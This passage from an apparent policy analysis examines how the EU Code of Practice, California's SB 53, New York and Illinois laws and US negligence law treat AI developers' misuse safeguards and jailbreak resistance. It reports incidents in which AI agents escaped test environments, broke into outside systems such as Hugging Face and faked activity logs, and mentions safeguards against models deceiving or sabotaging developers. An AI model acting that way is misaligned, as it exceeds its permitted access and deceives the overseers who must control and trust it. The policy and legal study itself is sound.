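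Whether safeguards are sufficient also depends on how the developer distributes the model. A filter on the company's servers cannot prevent misuse of a model that people download and run themselves. A developer that publishes its model's parameters would need safeguards that survive other people's attempts to train them away, or evidence that the model is not dangerous enough to need such safeguards.

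The chapter is more exact about theft. A signatory must protect its model's parameters from several kinds of attacker, including outside groups without state backing, which the chapter describes as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It describes no comparable attacker for jailbreaks. It could have required a filter to withstand a team of five experts for a month, for example, and anyone could then have checked the result. Without such a benchmark, one company may test its filters against an amateur and another against a professional team, and both may call their filters sufficiently robust.

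The Code could raise the standard for safeguards over time. Its recitals, the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, state that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond the industry's best practice. Now that Anthropic has built filters that add little to the cost of running a model, a rival with much weaker ones might struggle to defend them as state of the art. But the definition of "appropriate" also allows ordinary best practice, so the rival could argue that its filters only have to meet that lower standard. Nobody yet knows which reading the Commission would adopt.

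The developer must also test whether its safeguards work, and the testing must be more thorough the more the decision to release the model depends on them. For example, if the model would be dangerous without its biology filter, the developer has to make a serious attempt to defeat the filter. It must consider whether the filter works as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

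These demands cover only some of the evidence that makes a safeguard credible. The developer does not have to measure how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and no rule limits how long the developer may take to fix one. The chapter lists bug bounties as one possible way to monitor a model after release and to test the security of public-facing systems, but it does not require a bounty for jailbreaks. A company could comply by running a fixed set of prepared attacks if it persuaded the AI Office that this was a state-of-the-art method. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject that claim, because such tests poorly predict what a determined expert can do.

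#### Deciding and reporting

The developer may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again. The rule is demanding on paper, since a developer that followed it could lose months of sales. But the developer applies the rule to itself, using criteria it wrote, and does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

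The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. It can send the full report up to 15 working days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The full report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must describe every safeguard, how each meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations. It must also include the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer generally has to send an update on its most capable models at least every six months.

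This gives regulators far more evidence than a company usually publishes. The public gets much less. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. There are good reasons to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but these limits also make it difficult for outsiders to check whether the AI Office is asking hard questions.

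The chapter partly makes up for this by giving outside researchers rights after launch. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer decides how many are adequate and sets the selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days.

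If one of these researchers found a universal jailbreak, the developer would probably have to reassess both its framework and its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. It might not have to report the discovery as a serious incident, because those reports cover actual harm. If the model's involvement led to a death, the developer would have 10 days after learning of that involvement to send a first report. It would have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

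### The drafts and the signatories

Drafts of the Code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. CBRN weapons and cyber offence stayed among the main risks throughout. In the March draft, the drafters made large-scale discrimination a risk that developers could choose whether to consider. The final text lists non-discrimination only among the examples that developers should draw on when looking for further risks.

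The March draft of the Code of Practice had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final version has 10, partly because the drafters merged several. Outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it. The final version also weakens protection for employees who report risks. Not retaliating against them was a separate commitment in the March draft, but is now one example of a healthy company culture. The final version still has no numerical standard for resisting jailbreaks.

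By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same promises on misuse safeguards as the full signatories. It refused to sign the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed by then.

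Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show compliance. A company that follows the Code can use this as evidence that it has met its duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Act requires a company that does not follow the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. CSET describes the signatories' advantage as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company complies with the law if it follows the Code. The Act uses that term for formal European standards, so a signatory's position is somewhat less secure than that term suggests. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

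Meta must comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. CSET expected the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators would want from non-signatories too. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, interprets the Commission's behaviour similarly. He writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means. If he is right, signing mainly affects how much a company has to prove for itself. The text of the Code cannot establish whether signing has led companies to build stronger safeguards than non-signatories have.

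### The Commission's powers and its inquiries in 2026

The European Commission's powers to test models became more concrete on 10 August 2026, when its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) entered into force. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the parameters and the systems that run the model. It can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering their links to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

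In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminarily found that the company broke the law and sees a risk of serious harm. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine, and its investigative steps can interrupt that period.

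The Commission could use these powers to evaluate new models from Anthropic and OpenAI if the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' cooperation, loses access to them. Neither company could lawfully refuse a valid Commission order for a model that the Act covers. An evaluator with access to the filters and the model behind them could measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, without relying on the developer's own report.

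According to Mätzler, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

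In an October speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The last two bear on misuse safeguards, since a developer that monitors use carelessly will miss people who get past its filters. The requests therefore gave companies a reason to check this part of their work, but they are not evidence that the Commission found anything wrong with it.

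The inquiries that attracted most attention concern a different problem, models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

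The questions later became more detailed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. At that point it had not announced formal proceedings against either company, although some headlines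 had already described them as under investigation.

In these cases, the models broke into other systems while their developers were testing them; no outsider used a jailbreak to obtain dangerous help. The inquiries are good evidence that the Commission will use its powers against large American companies, which may make those companies take every duty in the Act more seriously. But they provide little evidence of how the Commission would judge a weak biology filter. A company might even respond by moving engineers from misuse safeguards to the containment of its own tests, because that is what the Commission is investigating.

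### The research exemption

The inquiries have also raised a dispute about what the Act covers. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article that sets the law's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, and lawyers have argued that the exclusion puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

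The argument is strongest for a model that no customer has used. If the law does not yet apply to the model, the company probably has not broken any duty concerning it. Lawmakers also had a reason for the exemption, because researchers need to build and examine a model before they know whether it is dangerous.

There are two good replies. First, Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks that may stem from the *development* of a systemic-risk model as well as from its sale and use, and that word would add little if the law ignored everything before launch. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the Act can cover models used only inside a company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that builds a model into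 its own product normally counts as having put the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

Neither reply is conclusive. A duty to consider risks from development could apply only once a model is on sale, in which case it would cover further work on the model but not the first tests. Using a model to run part of a business is also different from testing it in a laboratory. The exemption would be much harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the incident happened.

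The outcome matters less for misuse safeguards than for containment. A filter protects a model that customers can use, so a jailbreak of a released product would fall within the Act on either reading. A broad exemption could still make it harder for the Commission to investigate how a company tested its filters before launch. A signatory would have to describe those tests in its Model Report anyway, but the Commission might find it harder to penalise careless testing that the report did not show.

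### Higher demands, graded by the companies

The safety chapter requires companies to define risk tiers, test for four named dangers and bring in outside evaluators. CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went far beyond industry practice. It cited assessments that found that almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of those reviewed reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. CSET also thought the effects could spread beyond Europe, because training a separate model for each jurisdiction would cost too much.

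The Code requires less change from the companies that were already doing the most. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 standard two months before the Code appeared. For such a company, the Code probably adds mainly outside evaluation, reporting to a regulator and the risk of a fine. The argument about separate models is less convincing for filters than for training. A company can filter only some customers' traffic, as Anthropic does when it exempts vetted customers, so it could protect Europe better than the rest of the world. It would have little reason to do so while filters are cheap and an attack prepared elsewhere could still hit Europe.

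In November 2026, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, and to use its full range of sanctions where necessary.

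Both views are largely right, because they concern different parts of the Code. It requires most companies to do and disclose more than they did before, but lets each decide how strong its safeguards must be. That decision is not final, because the company must justify it to the AI Office, which can inspect the model and could interpret the vague phrase "sufficiently robust" strictly or loosely. How strong a filter must be under the Code therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing and able to challenge a company's reasoning.

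The AI Office may not have enough people to do that often. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of an Agence Europe article by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The drafters of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay, because frontier developers also want to hire the specialists who can break their filters.

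Outside evaluators could help assess safeguards, provided they are competent and independent of the company they are judging. The AI Office is developing a system to score them on both points. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. They raised questions about how to judge financial and managerial independence, which is difficult when developers pay for the tests. A strict scoring system would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly or inexperienced evaluator, but it would not set how long a filter must withstand attempts to bypass it in order to pass.

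## What California's SB 53 and similar state laws require of safeguards

California's SB 53 makes the largest developers write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the law itself does not require misuse safeguards to be robust, and it sets no standard for how well they must resist attack. A 2024 California bill would have let the state object to weak safeguards.

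### From SB 1047 to SB 53

That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or enabling catastrophic harm. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care, and they aren't bound by a company's own policy. So the state could have argued that a developer broke the law by releasing a dangerous model with a filter that an expert could defeat in minutes.

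The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists other demanding requirements in the bill: annual independent audits, safety measures before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and eight California members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. The new law kept published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and enforcement by the attorney general, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. The Carnegie Endowment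 (2025) found that other states' bills also moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to the bill's opponents as it moved through the legislature. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

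The idea of care remains only in SB 53's opening findings, where legislators wrote that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". Those findings create no duty, but the law leaves existing rights to sue unchanged, so someone hurt in an attack could still claim negligence.

### Which companies and which dangers

As enacted, SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the clause on fines names only large developers.

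SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

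A filter against biological weapons clearly addresses a risk of this kind, but a filter against hacking may not. If a criminal has a model attack a power company's network without supervision, the attack fits the definition. If he directs each step and has the model write the code, the attack probably falls outside the definition, even if it does the same damage, because a human is supervising the model. The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess cyber offence whether or not a human supervises the model.

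The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form outside AI models, so a developer need not plan for a model that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that gathers scattered public facts into a usable plan, which may help a novice more.

### What a framework must contain

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. Four bear directly on misuse safeguards: the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the mitigations that apply at each threshold, the review of those mitigations before release, and the use of outside assessors. The other six include protecting the model from theft and responding to incidents.

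The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law prescribes no standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore write that its own staff test its filters and that it invites outsiders to test them when it sees a need. The Code of Practice would normally require outside evaluation of that company's model.

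A company must comply with the framework it publishes. Most large developers already had voluntary policies, and the main change under SB 53 is that a developer that breaks its own policy now violates state law. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

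### Reports, whistleblowers and misleading statements

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model, can serve as this report. The company does not have to disclose how many hours its testers spent attacking a filter or how quickly it fixed the weaknesses they found. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

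Companies must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Misuse is reportable only when a catastrophic risk has materialized and caused harm, so companies don't have to report a universal jailbreak or an attack that police stop in time. They also wouldn't have to report the toxin research that Claude's filters let through unless harm followed.

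Whistleblowers may be the state's best source of information about weak safeguards. Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped filter tests it had promised in its framework. If her job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, she can tell the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments excluded freelancers, outside partners and many junior staff from these protections. This gap is significant for filters because developers often hire outsiders to test them by trying to get past them.

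The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company might announce that its biology filter withstood expert attack, and an outsider might break it a week later. The exception should protect the company if it ran a serious test, but not if its own red-teamers had already broken the filter.

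The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework cannot use the exception to avoid a fine. The size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

### The incentive to promise vaguely

A company that writes its own standard has a reason to write one that it cannot fail. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. Company A has promised not to launch until independent experts have attacked its biology filter for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Company B has promised to apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. Testers find a universal jailbreak for A's filter after 150 hours and for B's after 10. Company A must now delay its launch, rewrite its framework or break the law, even though its filter is much stronger.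 Company B can launch at once, because its managers consider 10 hours appropriate.

The fine is probably the smallest part of that problem. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate. A delay would cost far more than the fine, and a proven violation could frighten customers or help a plaintiff in a later negligence suit. Company A could avoid the problem by loosening its promise before the launch, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

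The company could also have made a promise that it controls whether it keeps, such as paying for 200 hours of expert testing before every launch. That promise is just as precise. SB 53 therefore discourages promises about how strong a filter will be more than promises about how much work will go into testing it. Promises about testing are still useful, especially if the company publishes the results.

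Precise promises can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy. Under that policy, the company could be forced to slow down if it found that a model was dangerous. Karnofsky recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The policy was voluntary, and a legal penalty for breaking it would probably add to that pressure.

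Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits the theory well. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, compares Anthropic's framework for the law with its voluntary policy. She finds the framework much less detailed, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, where breaking them does not in itself violate the law. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said competition was the reason.

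The split between the two documents suggests, but doesn't prove, that fear of SB 53 made Anthropic vague. A company might also want one stable document for regulators and another that its researchers can revise freely. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk under SB 53. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following it, the attorney general could argue that the claim was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

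Other pressures encourage developers to make precise commitments. Customers and recruits may prefer a company that makes clear promises, and signatories of the EU Code must define measurable tiers anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but also urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

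### Alleged violations

A company's safety commitment is easier to check when it includes a number. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two figures, but they could not have done so if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

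The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without them.

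OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed the model could not. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had only indirect tests of such independence, not a definitive one. Several critics found the wording clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the launch.

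The disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging the developer's work, not to stop people from misusing it, but the case tests the same mechanism that would apply to a misuse filter. OpenAI could be accused because it had tied particular safeguards to a particular level of danger, and the ambiguity gave it a defence. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the next framework should contain fewer specific commitments.

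Google faced a milder challenge the same month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When it released a much stronger version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, it first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the earlier model applied, then added that it had run more evaluations. Because the framework does not define "material", outsiders could not easily show that Google had broken its promise.

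The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint against OpenAI. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, said it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying. SB 53 does not assign any agency to inspect safeguards routinely, so the state depends largely on what companies publish and what insiders or outside groups notice.

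### The summer hacks and OpenAI's request

SB 53's incident rules did not cover the hacks of summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm, and loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press had pointed out this gap in September 2025, the day after Newsom signed the law. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the state might have argued that this category applied, but it would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated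 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

State officials have also pursued the matter by other means. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) joined several states in a letter to OpenAI. Bonta's announcement does not establish that the company broke SB 53, and his investigation, like the European inquiries, concerns containment rather than misuse.

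In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's proposal to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

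These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but they would do little about misuse. They would not require filters to withstand a set amount of expert effort, or require companies to report serious jailbreaks. A developer could sincerely support them and still set its own standard for misuse safeguards.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law than California's, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Releasing a model with a very weak biology filter could have violated that ban directly. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a rewrite, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the final deal largely adopted California's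 language.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. The act is separate from SB 3444, an Illinois bill to shield developers from some liability. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three states' final laws. All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and they define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. The table shows the differences that matter most for safeguards.

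| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

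New York may eventually require more of safeguards than the table shows. The RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The office might use this power to demand more detail about how companies test their filters. It is much less certain that it could also set a minimum level of robustness, since the law is mainly about disclosure.

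The Illinois audit is the biggest addition to California's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit should make it harder for a developer to skip promised tests or misreport their results.

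However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. If Company B promised only "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor could confirm that it had followed its procedures without mentioning the filter that failed after 10 hours. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's legal framework would probably pass such an audit because, in her view, the company designed it to be easy to comply with. Audits could even strengthen the incentive to make vague promises, since they make broken promises more likely to be discovered.

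Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are therefore unlikely to avoid these laws by leaving a state. They may have a better chance of avoiding them through a federal law that overrides state laws, which the White House recommended in March 2026.

### Is transparency enough?

Critics of SB 53 want someone other than the developer to set the standard. Gallagher argues that the law has weak minimum requirements, no independent check and nothing to stop developers from weakening their commitments. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar board for AI might decide how many hours of expert attack a biology filter must withstand, so that developers and auditors would use the same standard.

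Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to choose that number well. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst now at OpenAI, has argued similarly. A fixed standard could soon become outdated, and it might push companies to pass one test while attackers switched methods.

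Singer, Bateman and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence needed to write better rules. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Disclosure lets legislators learn in the meantime. They concede that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

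SB 53 collects little of the evidence that a standard for misuse safeguards would require. Its threshold for incidents is so high that the Office of Emergency Services may have few cases to describe in its first annual report, due from January 2027. Companies' transparency reports can omit how many hours experts spent testing safeguards, how long repairs took and which gaps in coverage remain. The law's defenders are right that a numerical standard chosen in 2025 might have become outdated, and Illinois has already built on the law by adding audits. But California could require companies to disclose this information without setting a passing score yet. Companies would then gain less from vague promises because outsiders could compare their filters.

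## Whether a developer could be held liable for helping someone build a weapon

No US court appears to have decided whether an AI developer must pay the victims when someone uses its model to build a weapon, but the victims would have a plausible claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a developer that releases a powerful model without reasonably effective safeguards could already be liable under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let injured people sue for compensation. The most likely claim is negligence, and RAND's primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, discusses misuse by third parties under that heading.

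The outcome would depend heavily on the facts. In one imagined case, a developer releases a model with a filter against biological weapons. Someone reports a universal jailbreak to its bug bounty, and six weeks later the developer still hasn't fixed it. A man with an undergraduate degree in biology then uses the same jailbreak, gets weeks of detailed help with growing and spreading a pathogen, and kills 60 people. The victims' families sue and must prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damages.

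### The five elements of negligence

#### Duty

The victims' families must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. This is usually easy, because everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm to others. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that most defendants don't dispute that they owed this duty. But people generally have no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. Choi lists an exception for defendants who actively increased the danger, and the families would argue that the developer did this when its model answered the attacker's questions.

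A judge can also exclude a whole category of claims from negligence because allowing them would do too much damage to ordinary business. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence. It also cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court weighed the consequences for the community and held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. A developer could argue that a duty to guard against criminals would force it to withdraw useful models.

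The families could respond with evidence that good biology filters are now cheap and rarely refuse ordinary requests, so a judge has little reason to fear that a duty to use one would cripple the industry. Victims of a cyberattack would find this argument harder to make, because filters against hacking block many more legitimate requests.

#### Breach

The families must next show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, the standard that SB 1047 would have written into a statute. The standard is objective, so a jury compares the developer with a reasonably careful one, whatever its own staff believed. In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal judge, expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

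B < P × L

Suppose fixing the reported jailbreak would have cost $200,000, leaving it open for six weeks carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, and an attack would cause $5 billion of harm. P × L is then $500,000, which is more than the cost of the fix, so the developer should have fixed the jailbreak. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, P × L is only $50,000 and the delay was reasonable. Nobody has the statistics to tell which probability is right. Judges also usually tell juries only to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, so the lawyers would argue mostly from more concrete evidence.

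The unrepaired jailbreak would probably be the families' best evidence, because it shows what the developer actually knew. The developer's defence would depend on how it spent the six weeks. That is a long time to leave a familiar kind of jailbreak unrepaired, but it may be reasonable for a fundamentally new one. The developer would look fairly careful if it had started on a difficult repair and was meanwhile banning accounts that used the jailbreak, but not if it had left the report unread.

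A rival's stronger filter would show that better protection was possible. Choi writes that a developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but would not be expected to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. The rival's filter would therefore be weak evidence against the developer when it first appeared, and much stronger evidence once several companies used something similar. In its defense, the developer could show that independent experts had attacked its own filter for hundreds of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, or that it had a history of fixing flaws quickly. A high score on a fixed set of attacks would be less persuasive, because the families' expert could explain that it doesn't show much about how the filter would perform against a persistent attacker.

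#### Factual cause

The families must show that the deaths would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. That means persuading the jury that a reasonable filter would have prevented the attack, not just that the model helped the attacker.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a filter becomes important evidence here. Suppose the best filter on the market takes an expert 60 hours to break, and the attacker was skilled and willing to spend 300. The developer can argue that the attacker would have got past a reasonable filter too, so its own weak one made no difference. In this case, the earlier report makes the families' task easier. If the developer kept the attacker's conversations, an expert could run them through a repaired filter and see which answers it would have blocked. The developer would reply that the attacker might then have found another jailbreak.

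The developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a textbook or a competitor's poorly guarded model. Weak safeguards elsewhere in the industry would therefore help a careless developer dispute causation, even if one rival's strong filter had already helped show that it breached its duty of care. The developer's own measurements of uplift could help the families rebut this argument. If its tests had found that novices could grow the pathogen with the model but not with a search engine, a textbook would be a poor substitute.

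All this assumes that the families know which model the attacker used. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never learn that AI was involved.

#### Proximate cause

A court can still reject the claim if the link between the carelessness and the deaths is too remote, and another person's deliberate crime can break that link. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to treat the link as broken only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. A frontier developer would struggle to argue this, because its safety framework names biological attacks as a danger and it built the filter to prevent them. Choi adds that the exact way an injury happens doesn't matter as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so showing that the jailbreak was ingenious would do little to help the developer. The developer would have a better argument if the attacker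 had downloaded the model and retrained it until it behaved quite differently.

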